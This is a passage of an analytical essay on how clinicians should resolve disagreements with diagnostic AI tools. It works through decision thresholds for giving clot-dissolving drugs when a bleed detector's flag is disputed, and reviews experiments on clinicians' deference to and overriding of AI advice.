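Most official guidance gives a human the final decision. Pozzi and colleagues quote several examples, including the European Union's AI Act, under which the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The American Medical Association and the World Health Organization also want clinicians to be able to override AI.

The best reason for this policy is that somebody has to answer for the decision, and it would be unfair to demand this of a person who had no power to decide otherwise. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a 2026 paper on medical ethics, argues that a clinician cannot transfer accountability to a tool that is incapable of ethical judgement. Verdicchio and Perin add the practical concern that if people start to hold AI systems responsible, they may excuse the humans who built or used them.

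This is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't help that person decide. A radiologist who overrides every flag and one who never overrides any could both comply with the policy. Under one international guideline, humans should overrule AI predictions "when necessary", and Pozzi and colleagues object that this leaves each user to work out when that is. A clinician who dislikes algorithms could often judge it necessary. Training may not fill the gap. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles and found that concrete guidance on the skills physicians need was still ambiguous.

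Overriding an AI system can also do harm. Pozzi and colleagues mention a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where a human overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. Their example comes from outside medicine, and they note that researchers have hardly studied patients harmed when someone wrongly overruled a correct AI output. Prasad, a physician and blogger, discusses a more radical claim from an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, that for some decisions a doctor working with AI will do worse than AI alone. Where that is true, giving the doctor the final say keeps someone accountable but leads to more wrong decisions.

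Future doctors seem to favour giving the physician the final say. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 687 of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while only 70 agreed that the algorithm's should prevail.

### Asking another physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". The physician makes a diagnosis, and then the AI system produces its own. If the two match, the physician may proceed. If they conflict, another physician must give an opinion.

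One argument begins with disagreements between doctors. A physician whose colleague reaches a different diagnosis should become less confident, and has to justify going ahead regardless. The two can settle the matter by exchanging reasons. A physician can't do this with an AI system, because it neither gives reasons in the relevant sense nor responds to them. Some programs show which features of the data most influenced an output, but the physician still has to interpret those features using their own assumptions. So the physician can neither check the AI's diagnosis nor properly explain rejecting it. Unlike an AI system, a second physician can also share responsibility for the result.

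Kempt and Nagel offer the analogy of a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. They think the physician in charge may not simply adopt that diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right, but a sensible physician wouldn't ignore the diagnosis. The colleague's death changes who can answer for the decision, but not how likely the diagnosis is to be correct. The analogy therefore supports keeping responsibility with living physicians, but doesn't show that an AI system's dissent should count for less.

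A second physician is also more likely to make a mistake where the first one did. In the Stockholm study of bleed detectors, the second radiologist missed 4.5% of all bleeds but a third of those the on-call radiologist had missed (8 of 24). The second radiologist still caught the other 16.

The policy affects how a reviewer would judge an override. Suppose a radiologist looks carefully at a flag, rejects it without calling anyone, and turns out to be wrong. Under the rule of disagreement, the radiologist erred by not calling anyone. A reviewer who favours deference would ask what justified rejecting the tool's advice, if the tool really was the better source. Under a bare right to overrule, the radiologist's only error was the wrong answer.

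### Agreement needs reasons too

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, think it is a mistake to treat agreement between a physician and an AI system as reassuring, as the rule of disagreement does. Two people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, so a physician who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation should be able to explain why it is. In the ear-infection experiment, most errors were "false confirmations", in which the physician and the AI agreed on the wrong answer. Pozzi and colleagues add that agreement with what the physician already wanted to do can discourage further questions.

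Jongsma and Sand argue that if agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, Kempt and Nagel should require another physician in both cases. AI would then make diagnosis slower, which might be a reason to reject the rule altogether.

Their point about justification is sound, but it doesn't follow that agreements and disagreements deserve the same amount of checking. In the earlier example with overlapping errors, the radiologist and the tool agreed that 7,968 patients had no bleed, but 30 of them did. That is about one in 266, compared with one in 14 among the flags the radiologist disputed. A physician with time for one more scan should look at a disputed one. The 30 patients are still a problem for Kempt and Nagel, because their rule would never send any of them to a second reader.

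Agreement between the physician and the AI also means less if the physician saw the AI's answer first. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, observe that diagnostic AI increasingly delivers a conclusion before the clinician has formed one. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a summary of their argument, Kempt and Nagel worry that a physician could "reverse-engineer" a diagnosis to fit the machine's. One of their remedies is a system that responds only after the physician has made a diagnosis. That is awkward in an emergency, where a bleed detector is meant partly to warn the radiologist within a minute or two of the scan.

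### Can a clinician and an AI system be peers?

Kempt and Nagel draw on the philosophy of peer disagreement for the idea that a colleague's dissent should lower one's confidence. In a well-known example that the philosopher David Christensen gave in 2007, two friends work out in their heads what each diner owes for a shared meal, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They saw the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, because neither has a reason, apart from the disputed sum itself, to think the other made the mistake. On the "equal weight" view, a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own.

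The friends are peers because they have the same evidence and are equally reliable. A clinician and an AI system usually have different evidence. The clinician has met the patient, and the system may have learned from more scans than any radiologist will see in a career. Equal reliability is also a hard test to apply. Pozzi and colleagues point out that philosophers measure peers by qualities such as intelligence and freedom from bias, which hardly apply to software. Clinicians also disagree about how AI compares with a colleague. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting skin cancer, some likened a second opinion from AI to consulting a colleague with more expertise, some to consulting a peer, and some to asking a "less expert colleague".

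How to combine the clinician's and the AI's opinions should depend on whether they are peers or sources with separate evidence. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one way to treat them as peers, by adding their probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling the total, which amounts to averaging. Suppose 10% of patients have a bleed, the radiologist puts this patient's chance at 1%, and the tool puts it at 80%. The average is about 40%. But if their evidence were entirely separate, each should shift the starting odds of 1 to 9. The tool's evidence multiplies those odds by 36 and the radiologist's divides them by 11, so the chance of a bleed is 27%.

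The two methods differ even more when the radiologist's and the tool's estimates match. If both are 70%, averaging them gives 70%, while treating them as separate evidence gives 98%. Both estimates come from the same image, so the best figure is probably between 70% and 98%.

A clinician and an AI system with different evidence aren't peers in Christensen's sense, but that is no reason to ignore the system. Doctors often change their minds because of blood tests, which aren't their peers either.

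Doctors know roughly why a blood test works, but philosophers disagree about whether a good track record is enough to justify relying on an AI system without similar understanding. Sune Holm (2023) distinguishes the "Validation View", that passing established tests of safety and reliability is enough, from the "Explanation View", that clinicians also need to know why the system produced its output. Holm defends the Explanation View. Funer (2022) takes a middle position in *The Deception of Certainty*, arguing that accuracy is often enough, but that for some decisions, perhaps most, the physician has to relate an average result to an individual patient and explain it to them. Relying on accuracy alone seems more reasonable for detecting blood on a scan than for choosing treatment for a frail patient.

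### A full dose or close monitoring

Pozzi and colleagues test the three policies on their imaginary lung-clot case. The AI system, PE-TER, has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as human clinicians. It recommends a full dose of blood thinner. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers monitoring partly because the patient is stable and worries about the drug after bad experiences with it.

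Deferring to PE-TER would mean disregarding what the patient told Dr. Parker. Overruling it would discard whatever it got right, when its output might have prompted Dr. Parker to consider the shorter course of treatment. Asking a second physician might produce a third recommendation, such as a clot-dissolving drug. Pozzi and colleagues think that all three policies mistakenly treat a disagreement as a contest that the better authority should win. Dr. Parker could instead reconsider, look for more evidence, repeat a test or adjust the dose.

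The shorter course is an attractive compromise here, but some decisions don't allow one. A stroke team, for example, either gives the clot-dissolving drug or withholds it. Even when a compromise is possible, it isn't automatically safer than both recommendations, so Dr. Parker would need evidence that the shorter course suits this patient.

### Does "who was wrong?" have an answer?

Pozzi and colleagues distinguish disagreements about what evidence is available, how to weigh it, and what is valuable. They argue that these call for different responses. The distinction also helps show when it makes sense to ask who was wrong.

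If PE-TER and Dr. Parker disagree about a fact, such as whether the clot is straining the heart, at least one of them is wrong. But if they disagree because they had different evidence, both answers may have been reasonable. Unlike PE-TER, Dr. Parker can see both the patient and the system's output, so a reviewer can fairly ask whether she considered what the system might have lacked and what she might have missed.

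Even with the same evidence, the clinician and the AI could give the earlier bleeding different weight. Part of this difference is factual, because a full dose causes some number of serious bleeds among a thousand similar patients, and an estimate of that number can be too high or too low. Estimating it well requires the records of many patients.

Sometimes a reviewer can find the fault without such records. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compared the patient with others who were stable and "overall healthy", even though the patient was 75 and had kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If a real system did that, its recommendation would rest on the wrong comparison group, and a clinician who knew this would have a strong reason to reject it.

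The clinician and the AI system might also agree on the size of every risk but disagree about which one matters more. Neither has then made a factual error, such as misreading a scan. The patient's priorities can settle the choice, but a clinician can be wrong about those. Failing to ask a patient who was able to answer may be a fault, whatever the outcome.

Scholars disagree about how far clinicians should involve the patient. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, leave open whether clinicians should tell patients about the disagreement. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that patients can't reasonably choose between rival authorities when they aren't equipped to assess either. That objection is fair when a patient is asked whether the scan shows a clot, but weaker when the patient is asked whether they would rather run a higher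 risk of a clot or of a bleed.

Real disagreements often involve all of these at once, and the clinician may be unable to separate them. Pozzi and colleagues note that the more kinds of evidence a system processes, the harder it is for Dr. Parker to see which of them led to the recommendation.

### When there are only minutes

A clinician can defer to an AI tool or overrule it immediately, but both choices depend on earlier work, such as finding out how often the tool's disputed flags are right at that hospital. The Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, calls for a human to make the final decision "where time and circumstance permit". That qualification matters in emergencies, but it leaves open what should happen when time does not permit.

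The most obvious difficulty with the rule of disagreement is time. In Stockholm, the second radiologist reread scans within a few days, which is too late to help a stroke patient. A phone call to a colleague who can open the images at once could be fast enough, if the hospital has such a colleague available at three in the morning. Kempt and Nagel assume that experts are present, and accept that where no doctors are available, the need to provide care outweighs their concerns. Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that a patient's right to a second opinion need not be a right to a physician's opinion. A second AI tool could answer quickly, but it might miss the same faint bleed as the first.

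The rule also doesn't cover what to do while waiting for the second opinion, and waiting puts one side's recommendation into effect. If the tool flags a bleed and the stroke team holds the drug until another radiologist calls back, the team is following the tool in the meantime. In the lung case, the patient goes without the blood thinner during the wait, as Dr. Parker wanted. Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion could delay treatment for a lung clot and harm the patient. That concern is serious in general and much stronger in the stroke case, but it is weaker in their own example, where the patient is stable and may not need the drug at all.

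Pozzi and colleagues' own approach is also hard to use quickly, because suspending judgement, gathering evidence and repeating tests all take time. They advise against one standard procedure for every disagreement because the causes vary. But a hospital can identify many of the causes before any patient arrives. A disputed bleed flag is mainly a factual disagreement about an image, so the hospital can decide in advance whom the team should call, how long it should wait and what it should do if nobody answers. For a treatment recommender, the hospital can tell staff to ask what the patient wants whenever the patient is able to say. To decide how long the stroke team should wait, the hospital would have to compare the harm from each minute of delay with the chance that another reader would change the decision.

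## What is the right decision when time is short?

Suppose the stroke team gives the drug despite the tool's flag, and the patient dies of a bleed. It is tempting to conclude that the team should have waited. But in the earlier example, 977 patients had scans that only the tool flagged. A team that gave the drug to all of them would be making the same decision on the same evidence every time, and 95 of them would turn out to have a bleed. If the decision was reasonable for the other 882, it was reasonable for those 95 too. (Letting the result change the verdict is outcome bias.)

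A test that leaves out the result has to be based on what the team could know at the time: how likely a bleed was, how much the drug could help or harm, and whether there was time to find out more.

### The action threshold

Let *B* be the average benefit of giving the drug to a patient without a bleed, and *H* the average harm of giving it to a patient with one, both compared with withholding it. If the chance of a bleed is *p*, giving the drug gains (1 − p)·B per patient on average and costs p·H. Giving it is the better choice as long as the gain is larger than the cost, which happens when

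p < B / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so the team can measure them in any unit, such as years of healthy life, as long as it uses the same one for both.

Pauker and Kassirer derived this kind of threshold in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In their version, the treatment helps the disease, so the doctor treats when the probability of disease is *above* a threshold. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write that threshold as 1/(1 + B/H) in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). In the stroke case, the disease that the drug helps is a blocked artery. If *H* is nine times *B*, the team should be at least 90% sure that there is no bleed before giving the drug, which is equivalent to a 10% threshold for a bleed.

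*B* already allows for the bleeds that the drug causes. *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity* (Emberson, Lees and colleagues, 2014) pooled nine trials of alteplase with 6,756 patients. The drug raised the share of patients who died of a brain bleed within a week from 0.4% to 2.7%. Even so, 32.9% of those who received it within three hours had no significant disability three to six months later, compared with 23.1% of those who did not receive it.

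### Disagreeing about the stakes

The chance of a bleed when only the tool reports one was 9.7%. If *H* is nine times *B*, that is just under the 10% threshold, and giving the drug gains an average of 0.03*B*, or 3% of what a patient without a bleed would gain. Either choice is reasonable when the difference is this small. The team should give the drug if *H* is five times *B*, which raises the threshold to 16.7%, but withhold it if *H* is twenty times *B*, which lowers the threshold to 4.8%.

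So a radiologist who wants to give the drug and an AI designer who would withhold it may agree on the chance of a bleed and disagree only about how bad it is to give it to a patient who has one.

The ratio depends partly on which outcomes count. Suppose only recovery without significant disability counts. Then the most the drug can do is take away the patient's chance of recovering without it, which was about 23% for patients in the trials who did not get the drug within three hours. If patients with a small bleed had the same chance, *H* would be at most 2.4 times *B*, and the threshold would be at least 30%. Anyone who puts *H* at nine or twenty times *B* must be counting something else as well, most obviously that death is worse than survival with a disability.

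Patients may see that differently. *A machine learning study of the effect of thrombolysis on outcome* (Pearn, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 168,347 stroke patients in England and Wales to estimate the drug's effect on those who received it. When patients got it more than about 155 minutes after their first symptoms, it typically lowered their odds of survival but still raised their odds of leaving hospital with moderate disability or better. A patient who fears severe disability more than death would value late treatment more than one who mainly wants to survive.

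Sinclair, Cook and colleagues likewise conclude that the values of clinicians and patients help determine when treatment is justified. Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the formula a number representing how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Doubling this number doubles the probability of disease that the patient should require before accepting treatment.

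### What a second reading is worth

The team may have a better option than immediately giving or withholding the drug. Suppose a second radiologist can read the scan at once, with the same 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity as the first, and that their errors are independent. Of the 95 patients with a bleed, the second radiologist catches about 85 and misses about 10. Of the 882 without one, the radiologist clears about 864 and wrongly reports a bleed in about 18.

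A second report of "no bleed" lowers the chance of a bleed from 9.7% to 1.1%, and a second report of "bleed" raises it to 83%. With *H* at nine times *B*, the team should give the drug if the second report is "no bleed" and withhold it if the report is "bleed". Getting the second report raises the average gain from 0.03*B* to 0.80*B*, before subtracting the harm from any delay.

| Harm of treating a bleed | Action threshold | Best choice without a second reading | Average gain from that choice | Gain with an immediate second reading | Gain with a 30-minute wait |
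|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times *B* | 16.7% | Give the drug | 0.42*B* | 0.84*B* | 0.69*B* |
| 9 times *B* | 10% | Either | 0.03*B* or 0 | 0.80*B* | 0.66*B* |
| 20 times *B* | 4.8% | Withhold it | 0 | 0.69*B* | 0.55*B* |

(The last column assumes that the wait costs 16% of *B*, as worked out below.)

In the middle row, overriding the tool and deferring to it are almost equally good, and both are much worse than asking another reader. If a radiologist overrode the flag without calling anyone and the patient bled, a reviewer who focused on whether the override was justified could miss the more important mistake, because the unreasonable step may have been failing to check with another reader. The same criticism would apply to a team that withheld the drug without calling anyone and left the patient disabled. In both cases, it applies only if another reader was available.

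Calling the second radiologist is worthwhile because it protects nine in ten patients who have a bleed. The second reading is still unlikely to change the plan of a team that was about to give the drug, since the second radiologist reports a bleed only about one time in ten.

Pauker and Kassirer also found that a test is worth doing only when the chance of disease lies between two thresholds. Outside that range, the result would not change the decision often enough to justify the test's risks. In the stroke example, if *H* is nine times *B* and there is no delay, a second reading is worthwhile when the chance of a bleed is between about 0.25% and 52%. Both kinds of dispute fall in that range. The chance is 9.7% when only the tool reports a bleed and 21.7% when only the radiologist does. When the two agree, the chance is 0.1% if neither reports a bleed and 97.9% if both do, so the team can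 act without a second reading.

This supports Kempt and Nagel's rule that a disagreement should go to another physician, but for a different reason. They were concerned with who can share responsibility, whereas here the second physician helps because the answer could change the treatment.

### What the delay costs

The case for checking is weaker if the second reader takes time, because the drug becomes less effective with every minute. In Emberson and colleagues' trials, the drug produced about 10 more recoveries without significant disability per 100 patients when given within three hours, and about 5 more when given between three and four and a half hours. Emberson and colleagues estimated that the effect would reach zero at 6.3 hours, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to nearly 14 hours.

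Pearn and colleagues found a slightly faster decline in ordinary practice. The drug's effect on the odds of leaving hospital with little or no disability fell to zero at 328 minutes. The median patient who received the drug reached hospital 90 minutes after the first symptoms, had a scan 19 minutes later and got the drug 31 minutes after that. These medians add up to a typical treatment time of roughly 140 minutes, which leaves 188 minutes before the benefit runs out. If the decline is steady, each minute of waiting reduces *B* by about 0.5%, so ten minutes reduce it by about 5% and half an hour by about 16%. Using the trial figures, the loss from ten minutes would be slightly smaller, at about 4%.

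A ten-minute wait would therefore reduce the gain from a second reading from 0.80*B* to 0.75*B*, still far more than the 0.03*B* from giving the drug at once. By this arithmetic, the wait would remain worthwhile for over two and a half hours, but the team would reach the 4.5-hour limit for treatment long before that. At five times *B*, where giving the drug immediately is a much better option, the longest worthwhile wait is about an hour and a half.

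*Thrombolysis for acute ischaemic stroke*, a review, reports that treating 30 minutes sooner gives two more patients in every 100 a favourable outcome. At that rate, waiting ten minutes for the second reader would deprive fewer than one patient in 100 of a favourable outcome. Among 100 patients with a disputed flag, about ten have a bleed, and the second reader would correctly withhold the drug from nearly nine of them. The reader would also wrongly withhold it from about two patients without a bleed.

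The harm from waiting for a second reader is small enough to accept for disputed scans, but not for all scans. Prabhakaran et al. cite registry data in which each 15 minutes saved was associated with 4% lower odds of dying in hospital and 4% higher odds of walking independently at discharge. If a hospital made every stroke patient wait for a second reader, thousands of people whose scans nobody disputed would lose some of this benefit.

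The harm from delay also differs between patients. *Stroke Thrombolysis*, a modelling study based on 2,258 Australian and Finnish patients, estimates that each minute saved gives a patient 1.8 more days of healthy life on average, but 0.6 days for 80-year-olds with severe strokes. A ten-minute wait would therefore take 18 days of healthy life from an average patient and 6 from one of these older patients.

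### When the check is not worth the wait

A check for something unlikely has to be very fast. If the chance of a bleed were 1% instead of 9.7%, with *H* still at nine times *B*, a second reading would be worth waiting for only if it took no more than about 12 minutes. At 0.5%, the limit would be 4 minutes.

Schlemm, Endres and colleagues, in *Benefit of Intravenous Thrombolysis in Acute Ischemic Stroke Patients*, reached a similar conclusion about a real check, an MRI scan before giving the clot-dissolving drug. MRI can show microbleeds, tiny traces of old bleeding in the brain that don't show up on CT, and the drug is riskier for people with more than ten of them. Schlemm and colleagues modelled how patients of different ages would fare with and without the drug. Because only 0.6% to 2.7% of people have that many microbleeds, they estimated that the MRI would be worthwhile only if it delayed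 treatment by less than ten minutes, and that for some patients no delay was justified.

They also found that the longest justifiable delay rises in proportion to the probability of finding the problem. A patient with three times the usual chance of having more than ten microbleeds could wait three times as long. Their figures don't apply to a disputed bleed, because microbleeds are much less dangerous than fresh bleeding and many patients who have them still benefit from the drug. But this relationship explains why a team can reasonably refuse a ten-minute check for one rare problem and insist on a longer one for a disputed flag.

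Checking also becomes harder to justify late in the treatment window. If the patient arrives late and the team is ready to treat at 260 minutes, but the only available reader needs 15 minutes, the answer would come after the 270-minute limit. Waiting for it would mean giving up the drug.

The threshold has also fallen by then. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) notes that the drug's benefit shrinks with time, while the relative increase in fatal bleeds it causes stays about the same. If the harm to a patient who is already bleeding is also constant, the ratio of *H* to *B* grows with time. On Pearn and colleagues' figures, the benefit at 260 minutes is 36% of the benefit at 140. A team that put *H* at five times *B* at 140 minutes should therefore put it at about 14 times *B* at 260, which lowers the threshold from 16.7% to 6.7%. If the chance of a bleed is 9.7%,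 giving the drug is right at 140 minutes but wrong at 260. A reviewer comparing two such cases could accuse the team of inconsistency even though it applied the same rule to both.

### False alarms by design

The same reasoning applies when people choose the AI tool's alert setting. If missing a bleed does *M* units of harm and a false alarm does *F*, flagging a scan is the better choice when the chance of a bleed is above F/(F + M). If a missed bleed is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should flag any scan with more than a 2% chance of one. Among scans just above 2%, about 49 in 50 flags will be false even if the tool is working perfectly.

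In the running example, the tool catches 950 of 1,000 bleeds and raises 900 false alarms. A lower setting might catch 990 bleeds and raise 2,250 false alarms. That is 40 more bleeds caught and 1,350 more false alarms, or about 34 more false alarms for each extra bleed caught. The lower setting makes sense if missing a bleed is more than 34 times as bad as a false alarm, which is quite possible if a false alarm takes only an extra minute of a radiologist's time.

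A false alarm does much more harm if the team withholds the drug than if it only rechecks the case. A flag that means "look again" can therefore sensibly have a much lower threshold than one that means "do not treat". If a hospital uses the first kind of flag as the second, some patients will lose a treatment that would have helped them, even though the tool worked as designed.

The setting also changes how much weight a disputed flag deserves. At the lower setting, the chance of a bleed when only the tool reports one drops from 9.7% to 4.3%. If *H* is nine times *B*, overriding the flag is about as good as following it at 9.7%, and better at 4.3%. A radiologist who doesn't know the setting can't tell which probability applies.

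A false alarm therefore does not necessarily mean that the tool malfunctioned or that its designers chose poorly. At the original setting, before any radiologist has looked, a flag means a 51% chance of a bleed, far above a 10% threshold. The scan alone justified the tool's flag, and the radiologist could be justified in overriding it once there was a second reading. To show a malfunction, an investigator would need stronger evidence than one false flag, such as a false-alarm rate well above what the setting should produce.

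### What the team cannot know

Few teams could do these calculations at the bedside, and the figures look more precise than they are. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that nobody can know the benefit and harm for an individual patient in advance, so doctors must rely on group averages. They also report that clinicians have not widely used the original model because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use in practice.

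There is at least good evidence for *B*. *Development of a decision analytic model to support decision making* (McMeekin, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that predicts a patient's chances of independence, dependence and death with and without the drug. The model covers strokes caused by a clot, so it can't be used to estimate *H*. Trial evidence for *H* is also unlikely, because researchers could hardly give a clot-dissolving drug to people with known bleeds.

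*H* is especially uncertain for disputed bleeds. The formula assumes that treating a patient who has a bleed does the same harm however likely the bleed was. But the bleeds that radiologists missed in Stockholm were mainly very small, and treating a patient with one of these may be less dangerous than treating a patient with an obvious bleed. If so, an estimate of *H* based on typical bleeds would make the team too reluctant to treat when a bleed is disputed.

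The team doesn't need to know the exact ratio of *H* to *B* to decide whether to call a colleague for a second reading. With a 9.7% chance of a bleed and a ten-minute wait, the second reading is better than acting at once if *H* is between about 0.75 and 86 times *B*. Two doctors who disagree about giving the drug should therefore still be able to agree on making the call.

That range assumes the second reader's errors are independent. If the second reader missed a third of the bleeds that the first had missed, as in Stockholm, a second report of "no bleed" would leave a 3.5% chance of one instead of 1.1%, and the range would narrow to between 1 and 26 times *B*. If the second reader missed half of those bleeds, the chance would be 5.2%, and a team that put *H* at twenty times *B* would still have to withhold the drug after a clean report, so the call would waste time. Pointing the second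 reader to the marked area might help, but it might also make them more likely to agree with the tool.

A hospital without a second radiologist at night can consult one remotely. Prabhakaran et al. recommend remote reading of brain scans for emergency departments that lack their own experts. In the trials they cite, remote stroke neurologists agreed with a blinded committee on 95.4% of CT readings. That is reassuring for ordinary scans, but remote readers are more likely to disagree with such a committee on a disputed scan.

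Some bleeds don't show on a CT scan, no matter who reads it. *Computed tomography-negative symptomatic intracerebral hemorrhage* describes a patient whose early CT showed no bleeding, although an MRI did. Additional radiologists would probably have cleared that CT too. An MRI is a more independent check, but it takes longer to arrange than a phone call, and a patient close to the 4.5-hour limit may not have time for one.

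## How do clinicians respond to contrary AI advice under time pressure?

A second reading helps only if somebody asks for it, and a hurried clinician may not. The radiologist in the stroke case could defer to a wrong flag or dismiss a correct one almost without looking. Researchers have observed both mistakes in experiments with doctors and nurses and in services that use AI alerts every day.

### Deciding before the advice arrives

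*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians, nearly all doctors, on 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. For each case, they heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment. Three cases had no AI support. In three others, a screen summarised the findings as they came in. In the remaining six, it also recommended for or against a transfusion and surgery once the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong, always on borderline questions.

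The odds of a correct decision were 80% higher with recommendations than with no support. The recommendations probably don't explain all of that improvement, and some of it may have been chance. In the cases with recommendations, the answers participants settled on before any recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% in the cases with only a summary, even though the two screens were identical up to that point.

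Many participants had made up their minds before the advice arrived. Wrong recommendations accompanied 102 decisions, and in 31 of these the participant had already answered and moved on to the next case. In another 34, the recommendation appeared before the participant moved on, and the final answer was wrong. Participants had already chosen 26 of those 34 answers before the recommendation appeared. Only two participants switched from right to wrong, and the other six gave their first answer after seeing the recommendation. The software can therefore have prompted at most eight of the 34 errors, though it may also have discouraged participants from reconsidering some of the other 26. A reviewer who had only the final answers and the AI's output might blame the software for all 34.

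Correct recommendations didn't change many answers either. Participants changed only 15 of the 66 wrong answers they had chosen before the correct recommendation appeared.

Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with non-experts that suggest why the order matters. In one, people saw an AI prediction first, and those with more time moved further away from the wrong predictions. In the other, people decided before seeing a recommendation, and more time made them more willing to accept it. People in a hurry seem to stick with whichever answer came first. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which covers AI in ambulance services, cites similar evidence that people rely on AI more when they have had little time to look at the problem themselves. If so, a bleed detector that finishes before the radiologist opens the scan would tend to cause mistaken deference, and a slower one mistaken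 overrides.

Time pressure can also make an error larger without making errors more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinically important cut-off followed the AI to the wrong side. The countdown did not raise that rate, but it moved the experts' mistaken estimates closer to the AI's number and so further from the truth. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because it is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right.

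### When the advice is wrong

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report much larger effects in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. In their experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest. The participants worked without AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting the relevant data, or with both. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

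Morey and colleagues do not give a formula in the article, but a performance drop of more than 100% makes sense if performance is the gap between nurses' ratings for emergencies and for stable patients. Suppose that nurses without AI give the emergencies an average of 7 and the stable patients a 4, a gap of three points. A 100% drop reduces the gap to zero, so the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% drop makes the gap −0.6, which means the nurses are slightly more concerned about the stable patients than the emergencies. This fits Morey and colleagues' report that misled nurses consistently took emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

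Nurses working without AI had found some of these cases easy, so they did not lack the knowledge to get them right. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the notes shown with the AI's prediction had little influence, even when they did not support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which seems to have outweighed everything else on the screen. Most participants were undergraduates, though, and experienced intensive care nurses might be harder to mislead.

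Explanations did no better in an earlier experiment with doctors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward. They prescribed fluids and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and then saw an AI recommendation that was either safe or unsafe. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations beside it. With so few doctors, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

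The following year, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, reported the decisions of all 38 physicians who took part. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations from reaching the patient, and 29% of the safe ones. Doctors who intervened that often in practice would protect some patients but deprive others of good advice. The 83% is reassuring, but the conditions were favourable because nobody was rushing the physicians and the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme.

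Wrong advice can help a doctor who treats it as a starting point. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 228 US critical care physicians chose treatments for up to six difficult sepsis cases each. A real AI system supplied the advice, and a panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians working alone chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time, although the difference could be due to chance. Always following the recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a little less fluid, rather than deferring to the AI or overriding it. These nearby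 treatments were often the best ones.

Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose optimally only 47.9% of the time, and those who saw options to avoid chose optimally 42.9% of the time. The researchers had expected this less directive advice to protect physicians from the AI's errors. One physician complained about "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A hospital that chooses the more cautious-looking display without testing it may therefore choose the worse one.

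Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar problem with source citations. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. The table compares their results with those of Mastrianni and colleagues and of the web-based experiment with dermatologists cited earlier for its counts of overrides and deference.

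| | Clinician wrong, AI right: switched | Clinician right, AI wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mastrianni and colleagues, with a countdown | 15 of 66 (23%) | 29 of 31 (94%) |
| Web-based experiment with dermatologists | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 487 of 569 (86%) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The physicians who accepted good advice most often also accepted bad advice most often. Time pressure can't fully explain mistaken overrides, because the dermatologists in the web-based experiment switched even less often than the trauma clinicians who had limited time.

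In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians who were right kept their answer against wrong AI advice in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. Checking whether a source really supports a claim takes time, so an emergency physician would probably find this error harder to avoid.

### Distrust in a survey, bias in an experiment

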